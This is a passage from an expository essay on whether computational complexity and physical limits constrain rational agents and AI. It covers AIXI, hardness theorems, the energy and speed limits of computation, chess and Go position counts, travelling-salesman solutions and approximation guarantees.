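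Paul Dagum and Michael Luby proved in 1993 that even approximating the probability is NP-hard in general, whether the answer has to be within a fixed distance of the true probability or within a fixed factor of it. (The fixed distance has to be less than one half, since a guess of 0.5 is never further off than that.) The fixed-factor case is hard because any estimate within a fixed factor of zero must be zero, so an agent could tell from even a rough answer whether the formula can be true.

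Random sampling does not solve the problem either. A program can simulate the network many times and keep only the runs that match the evidence, but if the evidence was very improbable beforehand, too few runs match to give a useful estimate. Dagum and Luby showed that no fast randomized method works for every network unless all NP problems have fast randomized solutions, which theorists think very unlikely. They later found a fast method for networks without extreme probabilities, which cannot encode a satisfiability problem.

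### AIXI

An agent in an unfamiliar world has an additional problem, since it doesn't know the probabilities that all these calculations start from. Marcus Hutter, a computer scientist, proposed an ideal solution around 2000, an agent called AIXI. In each round AIXI takes an action and receives an observation and a reward. It considers every computer program that could be generating what it receives, and gives more weight to shorter programs. The total weight behind a history h, the record of all actions, observations and rewards so far, is

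M(h) = Σ 2^(−length of q)

where the sum runs over every program q that would have produced the observations and rewards in h in response to the actions in h, and length is measured in bits. A 10-bit program has 1,024 times the weight of a 20-bit one. When a program fails to match what actually happens, it drops out of the sum.

AIXI predicts the next observation and reward by comparing the weight behind each possible continuation with the weight behind the history so far. It then chooses actions by

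V(h) = max Σ P(e | h, a) · (r + V(hae))

Here a is an action, e is what the agent receives next (including the reward r), and hae is the history with a and e added. The sum is over everything the agent might receive, the maximum is over actions, and V is zero at the end of the agent's planning period. This is expected utility again, calculated backwards from the last step as in the doctor's case. AIXI resembles economic man but lacks his knowledge of the world. Its fixed goal is to collect reward, and its unlimited computing power makes up for its ignorance as far as possible.

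No computer can run AIXI, because calculating M(h) would require running every program to see which ones reproduce the history. Some programs run forever without producing the next output, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that there is no general method for telling which programs will eventually finish. Running more programs for longer raises the estimate of M(h) towards the true value, but in general nobody can tell how close the estimate is.

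Hutter also described a version called AIXItl that a computer could run in principle. It considers only decision programs of at most l bits and runs each for at most t steps per round. Each program has to suggest an action and estimate its expected reward. AIXItl first searches through proofs up to a certain length and keeps only the programs that it can prove never overstate their expected reward. In each round it runs all of these and takes the action suggested by the one with the highest estimate. Hutter proved that AIXItl does at least as well as any other program within the same limits that passes this proof check.

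Each round takes on the order of t × 2ˡ steps, where t is the time limit for each program and l is the maximum program length in bits. The search for proofs also takes exponential time. A limit of 100 bits, enough for about a dozen letters of text, is far too short for any program worth considering, yet it allows around 10³⁰ programs. A computer that ran a billion of them every second would take about 40 trillion years to choose one action.

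AIXItl has a finite running time, but it would be useless as an agent. Russell and Subramanian, in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, call a system calculatively rational if it eventually returns what would have been the right choice when it began deliberating. Their example is a chess program that finds the right move but may take 10⁵⁰ times too long. A perfectly rational agent would have to make the best choice at every instant, and they say that no such agent exists except in trivial environments, because computing a choice takes time.

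### What the theorems depend on

Hardness theorems are mostly about worst cases. If a problem is NP-hard, then (assuming P ≠ NP) no method is fast on every instance, but some method may be fast on nearly all the instances that matter in practice. Dantzig's simplex method shows how much worst-case and typical speed can differ. It is usually fast, but in 1972 Victor Klee and George Minty constructed problems on which a common version of it visits every corner of the region of permitted solutions, and the number of corners doubles with each additional variable. Worst cases are a more serious concern for an agent with rivals, because a rival may choose hard problems on purpose, as the designers of encryption do.

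The theorems also describe how work grows with the size of a problem, so they do not establish how hard any single instance is. In 1981 Aviezri Fraenkel and David Lichtenstein proved that perfect play in chess on an n × n board takes exponential time as n grows. Ordinary chess has only one board size, so in principle a finite table could list the best move in every position, and a computer with the table could play perfectly and quickly. Nobody can build the table because it would be too large, but that limit does not follow from the theorem about n × n boards.

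Finally, most of the results depend on the conjecture that P ≠ NP. Nobody has proved it, although Huggins notes that complexity theorists believe it. If P = NP, every NP-complete problem would have a polynomial-time method. Bylander's result depends only on the weaker conjecture that P ≠ PSPACE, which is also unproven. Even if someone found a fast method for every problem in NP, planning and acting on partial information might still be hard, because PSPACE may contain problems that NP doesn't.

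P ≠ NP would also leave some room for good methods. It would rule out polynomial-time methods for satisfiability, but not slightly slower ones. The exponential time hypothesis is the stronger conjecture that satisfiability needs exponential time. Even exponential growth can be mild. A method that takes 1.01ⁿ steps needs only about 21,000 when n is 1,000, while a polynomial method that takes n¹⁰⁰ steps would be useless in practice.

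A few of the results don't depend on unproven conjectures, including the chess theorem, undecidability and the incomputability of AIXI. Another concerns a team of agents who share a goal but each see something different. Finding their best joint plan is hard for a class called NEXP, which is like NP but allows exponentially long proofs. Computer scientists have proved that NEXP contains problems outside P, so planning for a group of AI systems that cannot freely share what they observe is provably intractable in general.

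### Quantum computers

Quantum computers can solve some problems in far fewer steps than ordinary computers. In 1994 Peter Shor found a quantum method that factors large numbers in polynomial time, which no known ordinary method can do. But theorists do not think factoring is NP-hard, so Shor's method doesn't carry over to problems like the traveling salesman problem.

In 1996, Lov Grover published a quantum method for searching a list that has no useful structure. It finds the right item among N possibilities in about √N steps, and other researchers have proved that no quantum method can do fundamentally better. Grover's method would reduce a search through the 6 × 10¹⁶ tours of 20 cities to about 200 million steps, but Held and Karp's method needs only about twice as many on an ordinary computer.

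Quantum search would help even less with the list of the doctor's plans. The square root of the number of ten-day plans is about 10¹⁵⁴, close to the number of nine-day plans, so quantum search would let her plan only one day further ahead.

Most theorists expect that quantum computers cannot solve NP-hard problems in polynomial time, though nobody has proved this. An ordinary computer can simulate a quantum one, although much more slowly, so quantum computers cannot solve undecidable problems or compute AIXI.

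## How far could better hardware push back the limit?

Faster hardware only slightly increases the size of the exponential problems that brute force can solve. Physics also limits how fast any machine can be, because computers use energy, take up space and cannot send signals faster than light. We can use these limits to calculate the largest exhaustive search that any machine could finish.

### The energy cost of erasing a bit

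In 1961 Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, showed that a computer must give off heat when it destroys information. Erasing a bit means resetting it to 0 whatever it held before. Two different earlier states then lead to the same later state of the bit, but the basic laws of motion never merge two states of the world into one. The difference has to survive somewhere, and it usually ends up in the random motion of nearby molecules, as heat. The minimum heat for each erased bit is

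E = k · T · ln 2

where k is Boltzmann's constant (1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin) and T is the temperature of the surroundings. At room temperature this comes to about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules.

Today's chips use far more energy than Landauer's minimum. In January 2026, *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*, from the research organisation Epoch AI, estimated that the AI chips sold so far matched more than 15 million of Nvidia's H100 chips and would draw over 10 gigawatts. An H100 can do about 2 × 10¹⁵ operations a second on 8-bit numbers. Together, these figures imply that each operation takes about 3 × 10⁻¹³ joules, or a hundred million times Landauer's minimum for erasing one bit. The real gap is smaller because each operation erases many bits, but engineers still have a lot of room for improvement.

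Landauer's principle sets a minimum energy for erasing information, but a computer can avoid most erasing. In 1973 Charles Bennett showed that any computation can run in reversible steps, which lose no information. The program records each step, copies out its answer, and then runs backwards to clear the record, which takes additional time and memory. The principle therefore sets no fixed limit on the number of steps. In practice every computer will still give off some heat, because real machines make errors and have to erase information to correct them.

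### How fast matter can compute

Energy also limits speed. In quantum mechanics two states are fully distinguishable when a quantity called their overlap is zero, and a computer that flips a bit has to move from one such state to another. Margolus and Levitin, in *The maximum speed of dynamical evolution* (1998), proved that a system with average energy E, measured from its lowest possible energy, needs at least the time

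t = h / 4E

to do this, where h is Planck's constant, 6.63 × 10⁻³⁴ joule-seconds. It can therefore take at most 4E/h such steps a second.

The proof is short, and an appendix to *Spacetime foam* (2008) sets it out. Suppose that the system has energy levels E₀ = 0, E₁, E₂ and so on, with probabilities p₀, p₁, p₂ and so on. Its overlap with its own starting state after a time t is a complex number, with real part Σ pₙ cos(2πEₙt/h) and imaginary part −Σ pₙ sin(2πEₙt/h). For every x ≥ 0,

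cos x ≥ 1 − (2/π)(x + sin x)

Putting x = 2πEₙt/h and averaging over the levels gives

real part ≥ 1 − 4Et/h + (2/π) · imaginary part

When the overlap reaches zero, both parts are zero, so 4Et/h must be at least 1.

The bound still stands, and few systems can reach it exactly. *Systems that saturate the Margolus-Levitin quantum speed limit* (2025) identifies all of them, and shows that a system never reaches the bound if its state includes even a slight mixture of every possible state. Heat and noise produce such mixtures, so a real machine would probably always be a little slower than the bound allows.

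In *Ultimate physical limits to computation* (2000), Seth Lloyd of MIT applied the theorem to a computer with a mass of one kilogram and a volume of one litre. He assumed this "ultimate laptop" could use all the energy in its mass (E = mc², or about 9 × 10¹⁶ joules), which would allow at most 5.4258 × 10⁵⁰ operations a second. The design of the machine makes no difference to this total, because splitting the energy among N parts makes each part N times slower.

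Hans-Joachim Bremermann proposed a similar limit in the 1960s, c²/h, which is about 1.36 × 10⁵⁰ bits per second for each kilogram. Critics objected that he had misread Heisenberg's uncertainty relation between energy and time. The Margolus–Levitin theorem has a sounder basis and gives a limit four times as high.

The ultimate laptop could store about 2.13 × 10³¹ bits, but it is unlikely ever to be built. To use all its energy, it would have to turn its matter into radiation at about 600 million degrees, which Lloyd compares to a thermonuclear explosion. Even if it made only one error in every 10¹⁰ operations, correcting the errors would release about 4 × 10²⁶ watts of heat, slightly more than the Sun gives off.

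Lloyd also estimated how fast a kilogram of ordinary matter could compute. It contains about 10²⁵ atomic nuclei, each of which could hold one bit, and the electromagnetic forces between nuclei and electrons allow about 10¹⁵ operations per bit per second. This gives around 10⁴⁰ operations per second, still about 10¹⁷ times as many as all the world's AI chips combined.

The speed of light also limits how a machine can use those operations. In the ultimate laptop, a bit could flip billions of times before a signal crossed the machine's ten-centimetre width. Distant parts would mostly have to work separately. This suits exhaustive search, because each part can check its own share of the cases, but it works much less well for problems in which each step depends on the result of the one before.

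### The whole universe

Lloyd's *Computational capacity of the universe* (2002) extends the calculation to everything whose light has had time to reach us. The energy in that region is roughly its density ρ times c², times its volume, (ct)³, where t is the age of the universe. Multiplying by the age, and dividing by ħ (Planck's constant over 2π), gives the total number of operations so far:

N ≈ ρc² · (ct)³ · t / ħ

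If the universe has a density of 10⁻²⁷ kilograms per cubic metre and an age of about 10 billion years, the maximum number of operations it could have performed, N, is about 10¹²⁰. Lloyd estimated that its matter and radiation could store about 10⁹⁰ bits. Gravity might raise that to 10¹²⁰ bits, but he warned that a firm figure would require a quantum theory of gravity.

These estimates ignore constant factors, but that matters little for exhaustive search.

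### How large a search could any machine finish?

Suppose a problem consists of n yes-or-no choices, giving 2ⁿ combinations, and checking each combination takes one operation. A machine that can do N operations can finish the search if n is no larger than log₂ N. Doubling the machine's speed raises the largest n it can search in the same time by one, and making it ten times faster raises it by about three.

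Current AI hardware can be measured on the same scale. *Largest AI Data Center*, an Epoch AI analysis from June 2026, puts all the AI chips sold through 2025 at the equivalent of 20.2 million H100s, which together could do about 4 × 10²² 8-bit operations a second. The largest single site, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, has about 1.2 million H100-equivalents, based on two Epoch AI sources. *AI data centers* describes a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia as having 7% of Colossus 2's capacity, and *Huawei Horinger* puts the Huawei site at 81,000 H100-equivalents.

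| Computer | Operations | Largest n |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁸ steps a second, for a year | 3 × 10²⁵ | 85 |
| Colossus 2, for a year | 7 × 10²⁸ | 96 |
| All AI chips sold through 2025, for a year | 1.3 × 10³⁰ | 100 |
| 10 gigawatts at Landauer's minimum, one erased bit per case, for a year | 1.1 × 10³⁸ | 126 |
| One kilogram of ordinary matter, for a year | 3 × 10⁴⁷ | 158 |
| One kilogram at Lloyd's speed limit, for a year | 1.7 × 10⁵⁸ | 193 |
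| The observable universe, since it began | 10¹²⁰ | 399 |

The figures for AI chips are optimistic because they assume that every chip runs at its peak rate all year. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* warns that real performance can fall short of the specifications. Its ranges for the number of chips mostly span a factor of about two, which changes n by about one. Checking a case would also take more than one operation. If it took a million, every n in the table would fall by about 20.

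Even very large growth in computing power raises n only slightly. Epoch AI estimates that the world's stock of AI computing power tripled in 2025, which added less than two to n. It also estimates that OpenAI's computing power grew about 17-fold in the two years to the end of 2025, which added four.

Using the whole universe as a computer, instead of all of today's AI chips, would multiply the number of operations by 10⁹⁰, but it would only raise the largest n that a method taking 2ⁿ steps can handle from 100 to 399. The same increase would let a method that takes n² steps handle problems 10⁴⁵ times larger.

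Grover's quantum search would roughly double n for a machine that could run it at these speeds, raising the limit for the universe from 399 choices to about 797.

### Chess and Go

We can test Simon's own example, chess, against these limits. Its size is usually measured by the number of possible games, which the mathematician Claude Shannon estimated in 1950 to be at least 10¹²⁰, coincidentally the same as Lloyd's figure for the universe. But many games pass through the same position, so a program can solve chess without following every game. It can start from the positions where the game is over and work backwards, marking each earlier position as a win, a loss or a draw for the player to move.

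The relevant figure is then the number of legal chess positions. Tromp estimated it in 2021 and describes his method in *The number of legal chess positions is ~ 4.8 * 10^44* (2025). He first built a numbered list of 8.7 × 10⁴⁵ arrangements that is certain to include every legal position. He then drew two million of them at random and, with help from other programmers, found for each one either a game that leads to it or a proof that no game can. About 5.5% were legal, which gives 4.82 × 10⁴⁴ positions, with a margin of error of less than 1%. He needed the list because there are about 2 × 10⁷¹ ways to fill the 64 squares with pieces or leave them empty, and a random sample of those would almost certainly contain no legal positions.

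On the table's scale, chess is equivalent to n = 148. If a program needs a thousand operations per position, all the AI chips sold through 2025 would take about 4 × 10¹⁷ years to solve chess. At Lloyd's estimate for ordinary matter, a one-kilogram machine would be fast enough to do it in about a year and a half.

Memory is the bigger obstacle. The program has to store a two-bit result for each position, or about 10⁴⁵ bits in total. At one bit per nucleus, that takes 10²⁰ kilograms of matter, about a tenth of the mass of Ceres, the largest asteroid. The fifty-move rule, which allows a draw after fifty moves without a capture or a pawn move, could make this table of results up to about a hundred times larger. Storing it would then take roughly a seventh of the mass of the Moon.

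Tromp calls listing so many positions one after another "sheer impossible", and he is surely right about any machine that people might build in the foreseeable future. But the obstacle is engineering, because no known law of physics prevents a computer from solving chess exactly by brute force.

Go, a board game in which two players place black and white stones on a grid of 19 × 19 points, is far larger. Each point can be empty or hold a black or white stone, which gives 3³⁶¹ possible arrangements. An arrangement is legal if every connected group of stones of the same color touches at least one empty point. Tromp's *The Number of Legal Go Positions* gives the exact number of legal positions, which is about 2.08 × 10¹⁷⁰, or 1.2% of all arrangements.

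This is equivalent to n = 566. If every operation in the history of the universe had checked one Go position, the universe would have covered only about one position in 10⁵⁰. It also could not store the results, because there are at least 10⁵⁰ times as many positions as it has bits, even on Lloyd's most generous estimate. A program could save memory by following games move by move without a table, but there are vastly more possible games than positions.

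The difference between the two games comes mostly from board size. A 9 × 9 Go board has at most 3⁸¹ (about 4 × 10³⁸) arrangements, fewer than chess has positions. *Combinatorics of Go* (Tromp and Farnebäck, 2016) shows that on large boards each added point multiplies the number of legal positions by about 2.98, so a somewhat larger board quickly puts the game out of reach.

### When the limit does not depend on hardware

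Brute force may fail on a problem of fixed size, such as chess, only because today's machines are too small. When the search space grows exponentially with the problem size n, better hardware raises the largest n that can be searched exhaustively, but larger problems always remain out of reach. Somewhere between n = 100 and n = 399, exhaustive search goes from an engineering problem to a computation that nobody could have completed even with all the matter in the observable universe.

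These bounds limit how many steps a machine can take, but a clever method can skip most of the cases, as Held and Karp's did for the travelling salesman problem. Tromp and Farnebäck likewise counted the legal Go positions without listing them. Their program fills the board one point at a time and tracks only what affects the rest: the colours along the edge of the filled part, which of those stones still need an empty neighbour, and how they connect. Partly filled boards that match in all these ways have the same legal completions, so the program adds their counts and treats them as one. That leaves at most about 363 billion kinds of edge, which a computing cluster could handle.

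Physical limits therefore rule out finding perfect play in Go by checking every position, but leave open whether a cleverer method could find it. That is a question for complexity theory.

Chess is a borderline example of a problem beyond exact computation, but many ordinary decisions are larger. A firm that has to accept or reject each of 400 projects has about 2.6 × 10¹²⁰ possible combinations, more than the universe could have checked. If the value of each project does not depend on the others, and the firm can afford them all, it can judge them one at a time in 400 steps. If the projects compete for the same staff and affect each other's profits, it may have no such shortcut.

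## How close to the best answer can a limited agent get?

A firm choosing among 400 projects can often get very close to the best selection, even though no computer could check every combination. The hardness theorems concern methods that find the exact answer in every case, but an agent usually needs only good answers to the problems it meets. This is the strongest reply to the argument from intractability, and some of the best evidence for it comes from Simon's own example, the travelling salesman problem.

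### The travelling salesman since Simon

In 1954 George Dantzig, Ray Fulkerson and Selmer Johnson published the shortest round trip through 49 cities in the United States, with a proof short enough to check by hand. Yet in 1976 Simon wrote that no foreseeable computer could find a traveling salesman's shortest round trip.

Their proof compares a tour with a lower bound, a length that no tour can beat. A tour exactly as long as the lower bound must be the shortest. To find a lower bound, a program gives every link between two cities a number from 0 to 1, where 1 means that the tour uses the link. The numbers at each city must add up to two, because the salesman arrives once and leaves once. Linear programming then finds the set of numbers that gives the smallest total when each link's length is multiplied by its number. Every tour is one of the permitted sets, so no tour can be shorter than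 that total.

Suppose there are six towns, three on each of two islands. Towns on the same island are 1 km apart, and towns on different islands are 10 km apart. The shortest solution is a separate triangle on each island, 6 km in total. This isn't a tour, but 6 km is a valid lower bound. Every tour has to cross between the islands and come back, so the program can add the rule that the links between them add up to at least two. The shortest solution then has two crossings and four short links, 24 km in total. A tour of that length exists, so it is the shortest tour, and the program didn't have to compare all 60 possible tours to find it.

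A rule like this is called a cutting plane because it cuts away solutions that are not tours while keeping every tour. In larger problems, linear programming often gives fractions, such as half of a link, and the program adds thousands of cutting planes to push the values towards 0 or 1. When new rules stop helping, the program picks a link and splits the tours into those that use it and those that don't. It then calculates a lower bound for each group. If the bound shows that a group cannot contain a tour better than the best one found so far, the program discards the group. Otherwise it splits the group again. This method is called branch-and-cut.

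In 2005 and 2006 a team used branch-and-cut to solve a traveling salesman problem with 85,900 cities, which came from chip design at Bell Laboratories. *Certification of an optimal TSP tour through 85,900 cities* (Applegate, Bixby and colleagues, 2009) describes the proof. Cutting planes alone gave a lower bound 0.0007% below the length of the best tour. That was close enough to eliminate all but 265,259 of the 3.7 billion links, and splitting the problem into smaller ones completed the proof. The original computation took more than 136 years of processor time, but a separate program can check the proof in about 24 days.

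The same group has since solved other large problems. In March 2025 it found the shortest walking tour of 81,998 bars in South Korea, which takes 178 days. The University of Waterloo's *korea81998* puts the number of possible tours at about 2 followed by 367,308 zeros. Even Lloyd's universe-sized computer could not check them one by one.

It isn't clear which solved problem is the largest. The University of Waterloo's *Optimal 85,900-Point Tour*, last updated in 2022, still lists the chip problem as the largest. The group has also found the shortest tour of 119,614 stars, but its *hyg119614* page says this is two separate problems, because the catalogue has no distances for 10,215 of the stars. Finding the shortest tour of the other 109,399 took 127.7 days of processor time, according to its *hyg109399* page. A tour of 49,687 British pubs took about 250 years, so the number of stops is a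 poor guide to how hard a problem is.

For problems too large to solve exactly, the same method limits how much longer a tour can be than the shortest one. The figures for stars come from the University of Waterloo's *3D Star TSPs*, and those for the world's cities come from its *World TSP*.

| Problem | Stops | Longer than the shortest tour by at most |
|---|---|---|
| Bars in South Korea | 81,998 | 0 (exact) |
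| Chip design | 85,900 | 0 (exact) |
| Stars, core of one catalogue | 109,399 | 0 (exact) |
| Cities and towns of the world | 1,904,711 | 0.0471% |
| Stars | 2,079,471 | 0.00074% |
| Stars | 1,331,906,450 | 0.38% |

The true gap for the world's cities is probably much smaller than 0.0471%. The best known tour is about 7.5 million km long, and the 2007 lower bound is about 3,500 km shorter. In the fourteen years to October 2025, attempts to improve the tour shortened it by only 22 km.

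Finding an excellent tour takes far less work than proving that it is the best. The University of Waterloo's *korea81998 Computation* describes how Keld Helsgaun received the Korean data in December 2024 and ran his heuristic program, which repeatedly improves a tour by exchanging links. Within an hour it had found a tour 0.09% longer than the shortest possible. It found the shortest one the next day, but nobody knew this until the proof was finished about two months later, after 44 years of processor time. The University of Waterloo also reports that the program found the shortest tour of 40,426 Japanese convenience stores in 16 hours, and that the proof took eight more weeks.

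Some routing problems have been solved less well. Delivery companies, for example, must route several vehicles to reach customers within agreed time windows. CVRPLib's *Updates*, a public record of the best known solutions to such problems, still lists improvements on problems with a few hundred stops.

### Guarantees in advance

The lower bounds above apply to one problem at a time, and they show how good a program's answer is only after the program has done the work. An approximation guarantee is a proof, made in advance, that a method's answer will always be within a stated factor of the best one.

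In the travelling salesman problem, a simple method guarantees a tour less than twice as long as the best one, provided that a detour through a third city is never shorter than the direct route. The method starts with the shortest network of links that connects all the cities. This network is shorter than the best tour, because removing one link from that tour leaves a network that still connects them. Walking around the whole network uses each link twice, so the walk is less than twice as long as the best tour, and skipping cities already visited never lengthens it. In 1976 Nicos Christofides lowered the factor from 2 to 1.5 in a report from Carnegie Mellon, Simon's university.

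A guarantee of 1.5 is much looser than 0.0471%, but it covers every possible map, including maps designed to defeat the method. Guarantees are harder to find when the trip from A to B can cost more than the trip back, as it can with air fares. Nautilus' *One Way Salesman Finds Fast Path Home* reports that three computer scientists finally found an approximation method for this version that is fast in all cases.

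Some problems allow a guarantee as tight as the agent likes. In the knapsack problem, an agent has to choose the most valuable set of items that it can carry. Suppose that it can carry 50 kg and that the items are

- A, which weighs 10 kg and is worth €60
- B, which weighs 20 kg and is worth €100
- C, which weighs 30 kg and is worth €120

The obvious heuristic is to take the items with the most value per kilogram first. A is worth €6 per kilogram, B €5 and C €4, so the agent takes A and B, for €160. C doesn't fit in the remaining 20 kg. The best choice is B and C, which weigh exactly 50 kg and are worth €220.

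The agent can work out how far off it might be without knowing the best choice. If it could cut C into pieces, it would take A, B and two thirds of C, for €240. No selection of whole items can beat that, so the agent's €160 is at least two thirds of the best possible value. Allowing fractions gives an upper bound on value here, just as it gives a lower bound on tour length in the salesman's problem.

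Choosing by value per kilogram can also go badly wrong. If one item weighs 1 kg and is worth €2, and another weighs 50 kg and is worth €50, the agent takes the small item and has no room for the large one. It can easily limit the loss by taking items in order until one doesn't fit, then choosing either what it has packed or the most valuable single item, whichever is worth more. The packed items and the one that didn't fit are together worth at least as much as the best selection, so the agent always gets at least half the value of that selection.

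Rounding gives a much tighter guarantee. If the agent will accept a loss of up to 20%, it takes 20% of the most valuable item's value, which is €24, and divides that by the three items to get €8. It then rounds each item's value down to a multiple of €8, which makes A worth 7 units, B 12 and C 15. Finally, it lists the lightest combination of items that reaches each total.

| Items | Value in units of €8 | Weight |
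|---|---|---|
| A | 7 | 10 kg |
| B | 12 | 20 kg |
| C | 15 | 30 kg |
| A and B | 19 | 30 kg |
| A and C | 22 | 40 kg |
| B and C | 27 | 50 kg |
| A, B and C | 34 | 60 kg |

The highest rounded total within 50 kg is 27, from B and C, which is also the best choice at the actual values. Rounding could have led the agent to a slightly worse choice. Each item loses less than €8 in rounding, so three items lose less than €24, which is 20% of C's value. The best selection is worth at least as much as C, so the agent's loss is also less than 20% of that selection's value.

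With three items the list contains every combination, so it saves nothing. With many items, lots of combinations have the same rounded total, and the agent keeps only the lightest of each. For n items and a permitted loss of ε, the unit is ε times the highest value divided by n. No item is then worth more than n/ε units, no total exceeds n²/ε, and the work is about

n × n²/ε = n³/ε

steps. Oscar Ibarra and Chul Kim published a scheme of this kind in 1975.

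Choosing among the firm's 400 projects is a knapsack problem if they compete for a single budget and don't affect each other's profits. Finding a selection whose profit is within 1% of the best takes about 400³ × 100 = 6.4 billion steps, or about six seconds on a computer doing a billion steps a second. Getting within 0.1% takes about a minute.

### Problems with no good approximation

If some of the firm's projects exclude each other, the problem can become much harder. Suppose that all 400 are equally profitable and there is plenty of money, but some pairs need the same key person and cannot go ahead together. The firm wants the largest set of projects without a conflict. David Zuckerman proved in 2006 that unless P = NP, no fast method can guarantee even a small fixed fraction of the best answer. The ratio of the best answer to the guaranteed one must grow almost in proportion to the number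 of projects, so in the worst case no fast method can guarantee much more than picking a single project would.

The salesman also loses his guarantee if travel costs can be arbitrary. Suppose a map has 100 cities, and travel costs €1 between cities joined by a road and €1 million between any other pair. The best tour costs €100 if it can use only roads, and more than €1 million otherwise. A method that always came within a factor of 1,000 of the best would return a tour costing at most €100,000 if a road-only tour exists, and more than €1 million if none does. The cost of its tour would therefore be enough to tell whether a road-only tour exists, which is an NP-complete question. Sartaj Sahni and Teofilo Gonzalez published this argument in 1976.

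Bayesian inference has the same weakness, since even roughly estimating a probability is NP-hard in general. Some psychologists who explain thinking as Bayesian inference had suggested that the brain avoids this problem by only approximating the calculation. In *Bayesian Intractability Is Not an Ailment That Approximation Can Cure* (2011), Johan Kwisthout, Todd Wareham and Iris van Rooij replied that approximating these calculations is intractable too. To defend the suggestion, its supporters have to specify which features make the brain's problems easier than the general case, and show that everyday problems have those features. For example, exact inference is fast when the variables in a network form a chain or a simple tree.

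The argument applies equally to machines. It doesn't show that brains or machines reason badly, and the three agree that people may well use the methods psychologists propose.

### Does complexity limit AI in practice?

Gwern Branwen, an independent writer, thinks we can learn almost nothing from complexity theory about how capable AI can become. His essay *Complexity no Bar to AI* responds to people such as the technologist Ramez Naam, who argued that each further gain in intelligence will be harder than the one before. As Branwen reconstructs their argument, most tasks that matter are NP-hard or worse, so even the best agent can solve only slightly larger problems than other agents can. This brings slightly larger rewards, which add up to little in the long run.

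Branwen rejects every step. Proofs of hardness usually apply to methods that must give exact answers, handle the worst cases and be fully general, and an agent can drop all three requirements. He points to Jussi Rintanen's work translating planning problems into satisfiability problems. One problem, about airport traffic, had 13,840 possible actions and 14,770 conditions. Rintanen's program proved that no plan could finish within 65 time steps and found one that finished within 85. So although planning is PSPACE-complete in general, the program's plan was fewer than 20 steps longer than the shortest possible.

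An agent can also change the problem. A warehouse robot that sees badly can manage if somebody paints lines on the floor. Agents that face the same exponential growth can still differ enormously in speed, which matters if they compete. Branwen quotes the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who pointed out that robots trying to take over the world would only need better heuristics than ours, not a fast way to solve NP-hard problems.

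One reader of the LessWrong version of *Complexity No Bar to AI* objected that complexity is still a decent guide to difficulty. For example, sorting a list has low complexity and is easy, while simulating quantum mechanics is thought to have high complexity and is hard. The reader thought complexity was most useful as a guide when it described average cases and approximate answers. The objection seems fair, but the reader is conceding Branwen's main point, because most famous complexity theorems are about worst cases.

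Branwen and Kwisthout's group both accept that a problem can be hard in general and easy in the cases an agent meets. Branwen treats a record of practical success as enough evidence that those cases are easy, whereas Kwisthout and his colleagues want to know what makes them easy. The travelling salesman problem meets both standards, because the lower bound shows how close an answer is to the best one. An agent that plans a company's strategy or a military campaign usually has no such bound, so neither it nor an observer can tell whether its plan is 1% or 50% worse than the best.

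### Is human-like AI itself too hard to learn?

Van Rooij later made a much stronger claim about AI with Guest and other colleagues. They wrote in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (2024) that building a system with human-like or human-level cognition is "intrinsically computationally intractable". Computable, a Dutch trade publication, reported that she called it impossible.

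Van Rooij and colleagues imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who can draw as many examples as she likes of situations and how people behave in them. Her data contain no errors, and she can use any learning method, present or future. She has to find a program, no longer than a set limit, that picks a behaviour a person might show in each situation. The program only has to beat random guessing by a small margin, and she is allowed to fail most of the time. The researchers grant that a suitable program exists, because they assume that human thought is a kind of computation, but they argue that Ingenia cannot find it in a reasonable time.

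The proof uses a result that Shuichi Hirahara published in 2022. It concerns examples with yes-or-no labels, where either some short program predicts every label correctly or no short program does noticeably better than chance. Hirahara proved that deciding which is the case is intractable. If Ingenia had a fast learning method, she could run it on the examples and test the resulting program. If that program beat chance, she would know that the labels are predictable. Van Rooij and colleagues therefore conclude that no such learning method exists.

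Guerzhoy (2024) argues in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* that this last step fails. Hirahara's examples can come from any process that a computer can sample efficiently, but Ingenia's come from people, so a learning method could work on human behaviour and fail on the artificial data that make Hirahara's problem hard. Guerzhoy shows that the same proof would imply that it is intractable to learn to tell dark pictures from bright ones, or to classify the photographs in the standard ImageNet collection, which neural networks have done successfully since 2012.

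Human behaviour has a lot of structure. People's chess moves follow the rules of chess, for example, and photographs have regular patterns. Learning methods have biases, and some suit particular kinds of data, as the networks that succeeded on ImageNet suit images. So a repaired proof would have to define human-like behaviour mathematically and show that no bias makes such behaviour learnable.

People can carry out any algorithm, including some whose results are impossible to predict from examples, but they have small working memories and usually do such calculations on paper. Learning becomes easier if the data include the steps on the paper. Leaving them out would make the problem artificial, like asking a program to guess a coded message without its secret key.

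Van Rooij and colleagues say that the success of current systems is no evidence against their argument, because performance cannot keep up as situations grow more complex. A theorem about what happens as complexity grows can hold even if systems succeed at a given level. But this defence works only if the theorem covers human behaviour. Guerzhoy disputes that it does, and he seems to be right, though he leaves open whether human-like AI is learnable.

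### Does the last few percent matter?

Economists argued about small shortfalls from the best answer long before computer scientists measured them. In 1953 Milton Friedman defended the assumption that firms maximize profit, partly by appealing to competition. He argued that firms whose decisions are close to the most profitable ones grow while the others lose money and disappear, so the surviving firms behave roughly like maximizers, however their managers think. On this view, the gap between a satisfactory decision and the best one is either too small to matter or will soon close.

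Small gaps can matter to competitors. Branwen notes that a delivery company's profit may be only a few percent of its revenue, and that routing is one of its main costs. If a company earns €3 on every €100 of sales, cutting its total costs by 1% raises its profit by about a third. This supports Friedman, since a slightly worse rival could struggle to survive. But a firm gains a competitive advantage only by being better than its rivals. If every company's routes are 2% longer than necessary, none of them loses business because of it.

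Simon replied to Friedman in 1963 with his principle of continuity of approximation. If real conditions are close enough to a theory's assumptions, the theory's conclusions will be approximately true. He considered unrealistic assumptions a necessary evil, which scientists accept because their own computing capacity is limited, and he thought that someone has to check how far the assumptions are from the truth.

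Approximation guarantees show one way the principle can fail. Such a guarantee ensures that an answer is nearly as valuable as the best one, but the answer itself may be completely different. Suppose a firm has €50 million to invest. One project costs all of it and is worth €100 million. Two others cost €25 million each and are worth €49.5 million each. A maximizer buys the large project, while a firm that accepts anything within 1% of the best may buy the two small ones. Economic theory would then predict the value of the firm's investments to within 1% but get every purchase wrong.

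## What limits would remain if computation were free?

A firm with unlimited computing power could check every combination of its 400 projects, but it would still need to know what each project would earn. Several of Simon's objections to economic man concern such knowledge, which computing power alone does not provide.

### Missing data

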